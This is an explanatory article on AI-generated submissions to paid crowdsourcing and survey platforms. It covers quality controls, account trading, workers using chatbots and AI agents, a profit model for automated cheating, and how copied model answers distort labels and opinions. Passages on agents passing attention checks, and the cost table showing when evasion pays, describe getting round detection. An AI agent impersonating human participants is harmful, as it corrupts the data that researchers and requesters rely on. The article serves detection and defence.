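# AI-generated submissions in crowdsourced labelling: damage to data quality, detection, and the response of marketplaces

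## How paid online labelling works

Paid online labelling is a cheap way to collect many small human judgments. A researcher or company (the requester) posts short tasks on a website (the marketplace) and pays strangers small sums to do them. The account holder who takes a task is the worker, and each completed task that an account sends in is a submission. A label is a worker's judgment about one item, for instance that a comment is toxic or that answer A is better than answer B.

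Some requesters use the labels to train models, such as a classifier that learns to spot toxic comments from examples people have marked. Others have workers compare pairs of AI answers and use the preferences to adjust a chatbot, or have them grade a finished model's output. Behavioural scientists use the same marketplaces to study the workers themselves, through surveys and experiments. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) asked 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing why they had done so. The most common purpose was evaluating model outputs (58%), followed by annotation for qualitative analysis (45%), training models (38%), behavioural or cognitive studies (35%) and opinion surveys (33%). Most of the respondents work on language technology, so the mix in industry may differ. They mainly used Prolific (53%)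 and Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk (47%). MTurk closed in September 2026.

### From posting to payment

Toxic comments are a good example because requesters have had so many of them labelled. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, wanted to measure personal attacks among the 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, far too many to pay people to read. They had workers on the marketplace Crowdflower label 115,737 comments, then trained a classifier on those labels to score the rest. Fewer than 1% of the comments in a random sample were attacks, so they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, about 17% of which were attacks.

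The requester first splits the job into separate tasks. In Amazon's example for MTurk, a project to categorise 10,000 images becomes 10,000 tasks, and hundreds of workers can work on them at once. The requester also sets the reward, the number of workers per task and any conditions that workers must meet. MTurk required requesters to fund tasks in advance. Workers then browse a list of open tasks and preview the ones that look worthwhile. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, offered MTurk workers $1 to rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and answer some questions about themselves. The median worker took 13 minutes, which comes to about $4.60 an hour.

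Several workers label each comment. Kumar and colleagues chose five after a pilot in which ten people rated every comment. They checked how many ratings it took for the running average to come within 10% of the average of all ten. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments and five were enough for 78%, and each further rating added little. Wulczyn and colleagues used at least ten workers per comment, so their corpus contains more than a million individual labels.

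The requester then has to combine those labels into training data for a model. If seven of ten workers call a comment an attack, the requester can record the majority label, "attack", which discards the other three workers' answers, or record the share, 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both and found that classifiers trained on shares did better, even at predicting the majority label. The margin was small. Their best design scored 96.59 with shares and 95.90 with majority labels, on a measure of how well a classifier ranks attacks above harmless comments (100 is perfect).

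Requesters decide separately whether to pay for each submission, by approving or rejecting it. On MTurk, approval released the reward to the worker and a fee to Amazon. Under Amazon's rules, requesters had up to 30 days to review work before it was approved automatically. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advises requesters to reject work only when the worker plainly made no effort, not when the worker misread the instructions or made an honest mistake. Prolific's process is much the same, except that workers can also withdraw a submission. According to Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, workers with too many rejections are removed from the site, and researchers may not reject someone merely for scoring below an accuracy threshold. They can leave those answers out of the analysis but still have to pay for them.

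### Right answers and points of view

Deciding whether a comment is toxic often has no right answer, unlike deciding whether a photo contains a bicycle. In data from Kumar and colleagues, who deliberately included more contentious comments, at least one of the five raters dissented in some way on 85% of comments. Some of the disagreement is related to who the raters are. With other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identify as LGBTQ+. Wulczyn and colleagues report agreement of 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, and describe this as in line with other studies of toxic behaviour.

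How often workers agree on a label depends a lot on their instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group was asked whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and its members agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. The second was asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, given detailed guidelines, and agreed 93.7% of the time. The third was asked the same question as the second, but with a short definition instead of the guidelines, and agreed 72.5% of the time. A requester who wants workers to apply a single standard therefore has to explain it in detail, and the "right answer" is then right by that standard.

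Both kinds of task are legitimate, but disagreement means different things in them. Where guidelines fix the answer, a dissenting label points to a worker's mistake or a gap in the guidelines. Where the requester wants personal views, it may be exactly the information the requester is paying for. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the two ingredients in a formula:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

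Here $\mu_j$ is the population's shared answer for item $j$, $\delta_{ij}$ is worker $i$'s departure from it, and $\mu_{ij}$ is the label that worker $i$ sincerely believes the item should have. Carelessness and slips can make the submitted label differ from this belief. For a purely factual item, $\delta_{ij}$ is close to zero, and any remaining disagreement is error.

Sincere disagreement can also be more common than error in tasks other than toxicity labelling. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated AI answers. Workers disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributes fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. A requester who treats every outlier as a bad worker would mostly discard honest opinions.

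### The older quality controls

Requesters were using gold questions to catch bad work long before chatbots. These are items whose right answers the requester already knows, mixed in with the rest. Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases* describes a batch of 20 photos to screen for inappropriate content, five of them with known answers. A worker who gets at least four of the five right passes; otherwise the batch goes to someone else. Wulczyn and colleagues required workers to score 70% on an entry test of ten known items, which excluded roughly the worst 2%, and then inserted hidden test items at a rate of 10%. If the pool of gold questions is small, the same items recur and workers learn to recognise them, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds that workers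 can collude. Gold questions also work poorly for matters of opinion, because only the clear-cut items have an answer to check against.

An attention check tests only whether the worker is reading. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* allows two sorts: an explicit instruction, such as to select "Green", and a statement that no attentive person could agree with, such as that one swims across the Atlantic to get to work every day. In a study of five minutes or more, the researcher may reject a submission only if the worker fails at least two checks. Prolific also bans checks that rely on memory, so it would not allow the one Kumar and colleagues used on MTurk, which asked people at the end to recall which term the survey had used throughout (it was "toxic"). Neither passing nor failing proves much. Attention checks look different from the real questions, and *A General Model for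 Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out that a worker can easily pass them and still do the actual task badly. Prolific's *Failed attention checks* attributes some failures to real people skipping text that seems unnecessary.

Collecting several labels per item and taking the majority reduces errors because correct labels can outvote mistakes. If five workers each have an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. MTurk had a built-in tool that compared workers' answers and looked for a majority. Workers who copy from the same chatbot don't make independent mistakes, so the calculation doesn't hold for them. Majority voting also assumes that each item has a right answer. Röttger and colleagues warn that on matters of opinion it discards minority beliefs along with mistakes.

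The last of the older controls filters workers by their record. A requester can admit only workers with, say, 95% of their past submissions approved, the bar Kumar and colleagues set, or with a minimum number of approved tasks. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports a test of both filters on MTurk. In one of its two tasks, workers had to mark every mention of two given entities in a short document. Fewer than a quarter of workers with approval rates below 99% did it well. A follow-up run admitted only workers at 99% or above with at least 1,000 approved tasks, and 60 of 92 did it well. The groups in the main test were small, about 15 workers each, but the same pattern appeared in the other task, which suggests that a 95% bar is lenient. Raising the minimum number of tasks from 2,500 to the customary 5,000 did little to improve quality, and reaching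 5,000 took a worker about two months of mostly badly paid work. Approval rates are also less reliable when requesters don't review submissions, because unreviewed work is approved anyway.

In practice, requesters combine these controls. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a job in which workers judged how offensive tweets were, in batches of 40 questions. Each batch contained one attention check, two repeated questions to test whether workers answered consistently, and two tweets on which the research team expected no disagreement. The team discarded every batch in which the worker failed two or more of these five checks, which removed 12% of the data.

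### Four sources of bad data

Knowing that a batch of labels was discarded isn't enough to tell what was wrong with it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a project in which people ranked AI answers, 9.4% of the training-phase tasks were attention tests, and auditors also read the explanations workers gave for their choices. The project removed more than 350 workers for failing several checks. The reasons for removal included persistently poor explanations, pasted text and suspected use of AI, which are rather different problems.

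The oldest of them is the careless human, who answers without reading properly. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) reports estimates of how common this is that range from 3% to 46% depending on the sample and the method, with 8% to 12% typical. The paper's own study is a useful baseline because 1,112 Turkish university students completed a questionnaire on paper, in class, with a research assistant in the room, so no software could have interfered. When instructed to choose "Neutral" on one item, 126 of them (11.3%) chose something else. A similar failure rate in an online survey is therefore not evidence of automated answers.

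A scripted bot is a program that fills in forms by fixed rules or at random, without understanding them. Much of the literature uses "bot" more loosely. In *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research*, Strickland, Ferketich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 90 articles from 2020 to 2024, most of them about health research, and found that bots were the most often reported threat, appearing in 59 articles. But the review's definition of bots includes "chatbots and artificial intelligence respondents", so its count doesn't distinguish simple scripts from more sophisticated software. The review also lists people who take part twice and people who lie about who they are. These people deceive researchers about their identity, but they may answer carefully or carelessly, or use software to do the work.

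In an AI-assisted submission, a human worker enters the answers but takes some or all of them from a chatbot. Rilla, Werner and colleagues call this partial mediation in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026). The term covers everything from translating the instructions with a model to having the model write the response. An AI agent, a system built on a language model, can instead open the task, read it, click through the consent form and answer every question by itself. Rilla and colleagues call this full delegation. They stress that there is no sharp boundary between the two, because an agent may briefly hand control back to its owner when it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

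Gold questions and attention checks can expose careless humans and scripted bots because their answers tend to have little to do with the item. A language model's answers are relevant to the item and often correct. Velutharambath and colleagues note that the harm these answers do depends on the task. If a worker looks up a fact with a chatbot and gets it right, the requester may have lost nothing. But if the question was whether the worker personally finds a comment hateful, the chatbot's answer is worthless as data on that worker.

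Any check for these problems will sometimes wrongly flag a genuine human submission. Its false-positive rate is the share of genuine submissions it flags. Measuring this rate requires submissions that certainly came from people, so Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, had 211 people take their survey in person. Their five best tests for AI agents, used together, flagged five of these people (2.4%). Some of the other tests flagged more than 16%. A false-positive rate of 2.4% does not mean that 97.6% of flagged submissions came from machines, because the rate is calculated only from genuine submissions.

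## Where automated submissions come from and why they pay

### The bot alarm of 2018

On 7 August 2018 a researcher asked a Facebook group for psychologists whether anyone else had noticed worse data from MTurk. The third reply suggested "maybe a machine?", according to *Concerns About Bots on Mechanical Turk* by CloudResearch, a company that sells tools for recruiting and screening online workers. Others soon reported the same trouble, although a few had seen no change. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) describes respondents who contradicted themselves and typed nonsense in answer to open questions. Survey software estimates respondents' locations from their internet addresses, and it placed many of the bad responses in the same few locations, including Niagara Square in Buffalo, a lake in Kansas and a forest in Venezuela.

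Researchers disagreed about where suspicious responses came from. Ryan (2018), in *Data contamination on MTurk*, found such responses in an experiment from that July and left open whether they came from bots, inattentive people or something else. A commenter on Ryan's post argued that software was helping individuals fill in the same survey several times, and that whether to call this a bot was a matter of semantics. The distinction still matters in practice because a CAPTCHA stops programs but not careless people.

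In September 2018, Moss and Litman's *After the Bot Scare* traced the repeated coordinates to server farms, data centres through which people can route their internet traffic to hide their location. Moss and Litman then invited 560 workers who had sent more than 80% of their submissions through server farms to take a $2 survey. Over 140 did, as did a comparison group of 100 ordinary MTurk workers. Everyone in both groups passed a CAPTCHA and a trap for form-filling programs. Shown a picture of an eggplant, 89% of the server-farm group called it a "brinjal", the Indian English word, while 95% of the comparison group wrote "eggplant". Most of the server-farm group also failed a four-question English test that 96% of the comparison group passed. The server-farm group took nearly twice as long over the survey, which would be odd for a program written to earn money quickly.

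For *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) checked the IP addresses of 24,930 respondents to 38 of their own surveys, all of which had asked for people in the United States. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents were either abroad or hiding their location. The figure had already exceeded 15% in April 2015. Among those whose foreign location was visible, the largest groups were in Venezuela (about 18%) and India (about 12%). The team found very few possible bots. Six of 576 people stopped at the CAPTCHA in one survey, and none of 1,440 did in another.

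Some people answering from abroad gave good answers, but respondents who hid their location failed quality checks more often. In the smaller survey, 24% of them failed at least one of five checks, against 3% of those with ordinary American addresses. In the larger one, the figures were 48% and 9%. Respondents with flagged addresses also often didn't know what an American would know. Political views and party allegiance were closely correlated among ordinary respondents (0.86) and much less so among those hiding their location (0.45). Keeping all the flagged respondents in the smaller survey shrank the effects in its experiment by about 13% but didn't change the conclusions.

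*The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. It reports four studies over five years on MTurk, Lucid (another source of survey respondents) and other sites, and attributes most of the bad data to people outside the United States who had got into surveys meant for Americans. Litman, the paper's last author, describes the work in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Workers with a history of bad data gave the Indian English name for pictured objects 96% of the time. They said yes more often than no, as people may do when they hope to qualify for more surveys. Their guesses about the height of Mount Everest were swayed by a number they had been shown beforehand. The team also invited workers whose answers looked automated to video interviews, and met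 people who spoke little English.

Litman co-founded CloudResearch and so has a commercial interest in the question, but Kennedy and colleagues' results point the same way. A video interview proves that there is a person behind an account, but not that the person typed every answer. A larger limitation is that Litman's studies ran from 2018 to 2023, mostly before chatbots were in common use, so they can't show who or what produces bad data now.

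Researchers can easily mistake people for bots. In 2022 the psychologists Webb and Tangney concluded that fewer than 3% of the responses in their MTurk sample came from humans. Justin Sulik, a researcher in Munich, objected that they had counted unfinished questionnaires and treated failed attention checks as a sign of bots. Many real people fail such checks, as the Turkish students did on paper questionnaires.

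### The trade in accounts

A worker abroad needs an account that looks American to take a survey meant for Americans. MTurk asked for bank and tax details from people who signed up from the United States, but Kennedy and colleagues note that a relative could open the account for the worker, or an American could sell one. Litman's team found people buying and selling MTurk worker IDs in Facebook posts.

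The same trade exists for sites that supply labels to AI companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* followed sellers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups who offered accounts on Outlier, a labelling site owned by Scale AI, as well as on CrowdGen and Prolific. Outlier bases pay on what is customary in the worker's country, so a European or American account earns much more for the same work. Some buyers want an account of their own, while others work on one that stays in its owner's name and share the earnings. The reporters advertised for someone to do the work for 40% of the pay, and one Kenyan applicant replied that the Canadian owner of his current account gave him 50%.

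Account prices are hard to establish because many sellers are swindlers. One man in India offered access to an Indian account for $25. Another seller asked $70 for an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour, took the money, demanded $30 more and then another $50, and never handed over the account. The scale of the trade is also uncertain, but it clearly involves more than a few people. One WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members, and a man who claimed to manage a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. According to a summary in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, Business Insider identified at least 100 Facebook groups that sold real or fake accounts, about 40 of which were later removed for breaking Facebook's rules.

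People using bought accounts may still do the work themselves, and may even do it well. One of the Kenyans said he handled tasks in maths, chemistry and biology, and that accounts were suspended for poor work. But the requester has the wrong person's details. If a job is meant to find out which comments Americans consider toxic, careful labels from Nairobi under a Canadian's name don't show this. The trade also supplies expendable accounts to people who want to automate their work.

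### What chatbots changed

A worker paid per task earns more per hour by working faster. If a chatbot cut Kumar and colleagues' 13-minute toxicity task to four minutes, the $1 reward would come to $15 an hour instead of $4.60.

Workers used outside help before chatbots existed. When Kennedy and colleagues asked four questions about American politics and told people not to look up the answers, those with ordinary American IP addresses took 30 seconds on average. Those hiding their location took 135 seconds and still scored slightly lower, which suggests that many of them were searching the web. Chatbots make this help quicker and extend it to tasks a search engine can't do, such as explaining in two sentences why one answer is better than another.

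Chatbots also let workers hide poor English. In 2018, open-text answers like "NICE" and "good study" exposed the workers. Of Kennedy and colleagues' five quality checks, the one most closely associated with a suspicious IP address asked people to describe the survey's main task in a few words. Any chatbot can now write a fluent description for a worker who barely understands the survey.

Workers with nothing to hide may also be tempted to use a chatbot. Rilla and colleagues list translation, better phrasing and relief from tedious work among the reasons for using one, and some of those who do so presumably think they are improving their answers. In the team's pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants tried at least once to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This figure is an upper limit on chatbot use, because people also copy text for other reasons. Some of the answers almost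 certainly came from a chatbot, including one that contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

Most of this evidence comes from surveys, but labelling companies have had the problem too. Futurism, citing internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained, describes a Scale AI project that was supposed to employ experts to train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors swamped it with spam, including gibberish, false information and text generated with GPT. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes private WhatsApp groups in which labellers share tips on finding good work and sometimes on having an AI model do it.

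### What AI agents changed

Someone who uses a chatbot still has to open each task, copy the text across and enter the answer, which limits how much one person can submit. An AI agent largely removes that limit. Rilla and colleagues point out that one person could run agents on many studies at once, which makes spare accounts far more useful than they are to someone working by hand.

In *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) warn that organised operations, not just individuals using chatbots or agents, could impersonate participants in large numbers. They call this scenario speculative. The account sellers show that people already organise this sort of fraud with human labour, but not that they have switched to agents.

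*Tur[k]ingBench* (Xu, Kordi and colleagues, 2024) tests how well agents do real labelling work, using 158 task pages written for MTurk workers. The tasks include judging sentiment, checking facts, rating dialogue and describing images, and have an average of about 16 fields each. Models are scored by comparing their entries with those of the original workers. The best model, a version of GPT-4 given both an image of the page and its code, scored 41.7%. Leaving every field untouched scored 7.8%, because some tasks require no changes.

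That gap was smaller than it looks. A score of 100% meant reproducing the workers' recorded answers, which even another careful person wouldn't do on matters of opinion or in free text. One of the researchers read 134 answers from a later model, GPT-4o, and agreed with 60% of them. But the researchers also made the test easier by telling the models which fields to fill in. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a historical starting point and weak evidence about the agents that workers could use today.

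The newer results come from surveys. Zhang and colleagues gave three commercial agents (ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus) fewer than 150 words of instructions, and all three completed a survey with sliders, typed answers and questions about sounds and images. The team analysed only completed runs, so the study doesn't measure how often agents get stuck. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reports that an AI agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

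A labelling page has much the same parts as a survey page: instructions, something to look at, buttons and text boxes. Current agents are therefore unlikely to have trouble operating one, but the quality of their labels probably depends on the task. Anders and colleagues, for example, describe agents that judged two circles to be the same size when any person could see that they weren't. An agent with that weakness might label the tone of a comment well but measure objects in a photo badly.

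None of this shows how many workers use agents. Sulik replied to Westwood that something can be possible without being common. Litman compared an agent taking its maker's own survey to stealing from a piggy bank, and getting an agent through a marketplace's defences to robbing a bank vault. Westwood agrees that rushing through surveys for the money is probably still the most common form of fraud, but expects that groups that sell accounts can build agents at least as good as one professor's.

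### When a machine-made submission pays

Whether those groups bother depends on what they can earn. A simple formula gives the expected profit from one submission:

$$\text{profit} = a \times w - c - b \times V$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the requester approves the submission, $w$ is the pay, $c$ is the cost of running the software, $b$ is the chance that the submission gets the account banned, and $V$ is what the account is worth to its user. In an invented example, the chance of approval is 95%, the pay is $1, the software costs 10 cents to run, the chance of a ban is 2%, and the account is worth $30. The expected income is 95 cents. Subtracting 10 cents for the software and 60 cents for the risk to the account leaves an expected profit of 25 cents. If the chance of a ban rises to 3%, the risk costs 90 cents, and the profit becomes a loss of 5 cents.

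Each submission earns 85 cents after running costs, so a $30 account has to last about 35 submissions to pay for itself. An account lasts 50 submissions on average if each one carries a 2% chance of a ban, but only 33 if the chance is 3%.

A marketplace can therefore make cheating unprofitable even if it misses nearly all of it on any given task. Bans reduce the profit much more than rejections do. In the example, the profit falls to zero if requesters reject 30% of machine-made submissions instead of 5%, or if the chance of a ban rises from 2% to 2.8%. Rejections can also lead to bans, since Prolific removes workers with too many rejections, but a requester who quietly drops bad data and pays anyway raises neither rate.

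The cost of running an agent varies widely. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* puts the cost of Westwood's agent at about five cents per response, against typical pay of $1.50 for a survey. At that cost, the same $30 account would be worth risking if the chance of a ban were below 4.6%. The one agent that passed all of Zhang and colleagues' tests cost $6.23 per survey, for pay of $1, so it would have lost money even with no risk of a ban. Good checks can therefore work by making an agent too expensive to run, even if they never catch it.

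The next table gives the ban chance per submission at which the profit falls to zero, for different levels of pay and account value. It uses the same 95% approval chance and 10-cent running cost.

| Pay per submission | Account worth $5 | Account worth $30 | Account worth $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| $1 | 17% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| $10 | profitable even if a ban is certain | 31% | 1.9% |

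Cheap tasks can be worth automating because nobody has much reason to inspect the submissions. A reviewer on $15 an hour who spends one minute on a 20-cent submission costs 25 cents, more than the work itself. If no one checks, the chance of a ban is close to zero, and any task that pays more than the running cost is worth automating. With inspection, cheap tasks would be the easiest to protect, because there is so little to gain from each one. At 20 cents, banning a $30 account once in every 300 or so machine-made submissions would be enough, and at 10 cents the pay wouldn't cover the software.

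Low pay also affects honest workers differently because they spend their own time on each task. The formula leaves that time out because an agent's owner spends hardly any. A $1 task that takes a person thirteen minutes is a bad deal for most Americans but a good one for somebody whose software does it for 10 cents. If the requester keeps pay low, honest workers may be the first to leave. Raising pay should bring some of them back, but it also makes each fake submission that gets accepted worth more, so the checks have to improve too.

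Whatever a task pays, the threat of a ban deters cheating less when accounts are easy to replace. A worker who has spent two months building up 5,000 approved tasks on MTurk might value the account at $500, so a 0.2% chance of a ban is enough to make cheating on a $1 task unprofitable. Someone with a stock of $5 accounts can accept a 10% chance. The same detection system may therefore deter established workers, who were less likely to automate their work in the first place, but have little effect on people who buy accounts in bulk. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that some labellers keep several accounts as a hedge against suspension.

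Spreading work across many accounts doesn't limit the loss if they are all banned together. The man who said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts couldn't work out how they had been detected. If each was worth $30 and one mistake had exposed them all, it would have cost him $1,200 instead of $30. Even a 0.1% chance of such a ban per submission would then mean an expected loss of $1.20, more than the 85 cents he could make on each $1 task.

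## What machine-made answers do to a set of labels

A few machine-made submissions needn't spoil a dataset, because a majority vote can correct some bad labels. But this works only if workers make errors independently, and those who use the same chatbot tend to be wrong about the same items.

### How copying undermines a majority vote

In the earlier example, five workers are each right 80% of the time. If they answer a yes/no question, such as whether a comment contains a threat, and their mistakes are independent, exactly three of them are right 20.5% of the time, four 41.0% and all five 32.8%. The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time.

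Suppose two of the five paste the question into the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time. Each label is as reliable as before, but the two copied labels are always right or wrong together. When the chatbot is right, the majority is wrong only if all three other workers are wrong, so it is right 99.2% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, the majority is right only if all three others are right, which happens 51.2% of the time. Weighting the two cases by 80% and 20% gives 89.6%. If a third worker copies, the chatbot's answer always wins the vote, so the five labels the requester paid for are together right 80% of the time, the same as a single label.

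| The five workers | Majority is right | Average agreement between two workers | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent | 94.2% | 68% | 0.1% |
| Three independent, two copying | 89.6% | 71% | 0.4% |
| Two independent, three copying | 80% | 78% | 1.5% |
| Three independent, two random bots | 82.4% | 55% | 1.5% |

Two independent workers agree 68% of the time, because both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. Copiers always agree with each other, so average agreement rises as the majority vote gets worse, even though requesters usually take high agreement as a sign of good labels. Two bots that answer at random damage the vote more than two copiers do, but they also lower agreement to 55%, which gives the requester a reason to investigate. The bots would also fail about half of any yes/no gold questions, while the copiers would do as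 well on them as anyone else.

An unexplained rise in agreement can be a warning sign of AI-generated answers. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that AI agents are often nearly identical, so answers converge as agents make up more of the sample, even if each answer looks normal. Requesters need to know how much agreement to expect before they can use this sign. Clearer instructions also raise agreement, as Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines did.

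Workers don't all use the same chatbot, of course. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much that helps by having nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human labellers had said. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the nine were worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

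Here $k$ is the number of voters and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If models with the same individual error rates had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

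The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each came from two different companies, so it may not help much if one worker uses Claude and another uses Gemini. Human labellers weren't fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, because people disagreed much more about some items than about others. The 94.2% in the example is therefore too optimistic for real workers, but groups of people are still more independent than groups of models. The test included many items on which people disagree, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes a minority reading.

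Better models may still make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors overlapped, even if they came from different companies. A more capable chatbot makes fewer mistakes, but other chatbots may share a larger proportion of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, yet their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

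All these tests used models alone. A worker who consults a chatbot can still disagree with it, and Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how often that happens in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They recruited 410 people on Prolific to label quotations from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotations about COVID-19 vaccination and community life in New York. Without help, the majority applied 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority applied 81% to 87%. All five workers applied 8% of GPT-4's themes without help, and 38% when the page had the suggestions already highlighted.

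The workers who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident. They failed the comprehension questions about as often as the others, so those questions wouldn't have revealed the suggestions' influence. The theme of basing decisions on data rose from 4 quotations without suggestions to 19 with them. An analyst using the assisted labels would have concluded that people often based their vaccine decisions on data, although unaided workers had seldom seen this in the conversations.

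The suggestions influenced labels more in this experiment than a chatbot normally would on a marketplace, because everyone in the assisted groups saw the same suggestions, whereas only some marketplace workers would consult a chatbot. But those who did so to save time might follow it more closely than Schroeder and colleagues' workers did, since the workers in the experiment had no such motive and still had to consider each quotation.

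### Lost opinions

When a requester wants workers' own opinions, a label copied from an AI replaces one of those opinions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories with records of their submissions. It found that 55% of the 7,100 AI-assisted submissions included help with a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference. The help also went beyond writing, as 53% involved a choice, a rating or another short, fixed answer.

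When workers copy a chatbot's answers, they do the most damage to the record of views that few people hold. If 30% of people find a comment toxic, a requester who asks five people has an 83% chance of hearing from at least one who does. If two of the five copy a chatbot that calls the comment harmless, the chance falls to 66%. If 40% of all workers copy, the recorded share of people who find the comment toxic settles at 18% instead of 30%, however many labels the requester buys. This distortion matters because Wulczyn and colleagues got better classifiers by training on such shares than on majority labels.

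The best evidence of what is lost when models answer in place of people comes from written answers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT's release with model-generated ones. The model-generated answers were more alike and more positive, especially on sensitive questions about social groups. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, adds that people wrote more concretely and emotionally, and used more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans, while the models' answers were neutral and abstract.

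Researchers who study prejudice need hostile answers. Xu told Zulkey that if people used AI to fill in a workplace survey on diversity, their employer could think that discrimination isn't a problem. Similarly, if workers on a labelling task who find slurs funny let a chatbot answer for them, a requester measuring how people react to slurs would record more disapproval than there is.

The comparison has limits. The researchers generated the model's answers themselves, whereas the Prolific workers they surveyed most often said they used AI for help expressing their thoughts. If a worker asks a chatbot to word a view they already hold, the answer may lose some anger and detail but keep the opinion. Xu is more worried about people who ask the chatbot what to think. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

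Ratings may be affected in a similar way. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that models' answers to questionnaires can vary less than people's. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (2026) reviews research showing that models also lean towards socially desirable answers when they infer that someone is evaluating them. Such a bias doesn't average out, because the copied answers all lean the same way.

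AI-generated answers may hide the views of some groups more than others. In the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, people who were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to say that they had used AI for writing. If Black workers copy from a chatbot more often than White workers, and the chatbot gives everyone much the same answer, the requester will underestimate any difference between the two groups' opinions. Because raters gave their own views, Kumar and colleagues could detect that LGBTQ+ raters found more comments toxic. Chatbots may also understate the variety within the groups they write about. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024) found that ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about White Americans.

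### Weaker and stronger effects in experiments

Behavioural scientists often use marketplaces to compare two groups, for instance people who read a warning before rating a comment and people who don't. They commonly express the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. An effect of 0.40 means that the two groups' averages are 0.40 standard deviations apart. If machine-made answers make up a share $q$ of both groups, the study will find roughly

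$$d_{\text{observed}} = (1-q) \times d_{\text{people}} + q \times d_{\text{machine}}$$

where $d_{\text{people}}$ is the warning's effect on people and $d_{\text{machine}}$ its effect on the machine-made answers. If the warning doesn't affect those answers at all, 10% assistance shrinks an effect of 0.40 to 0.36. At 1% it would be 0.396, which nobody would notice.

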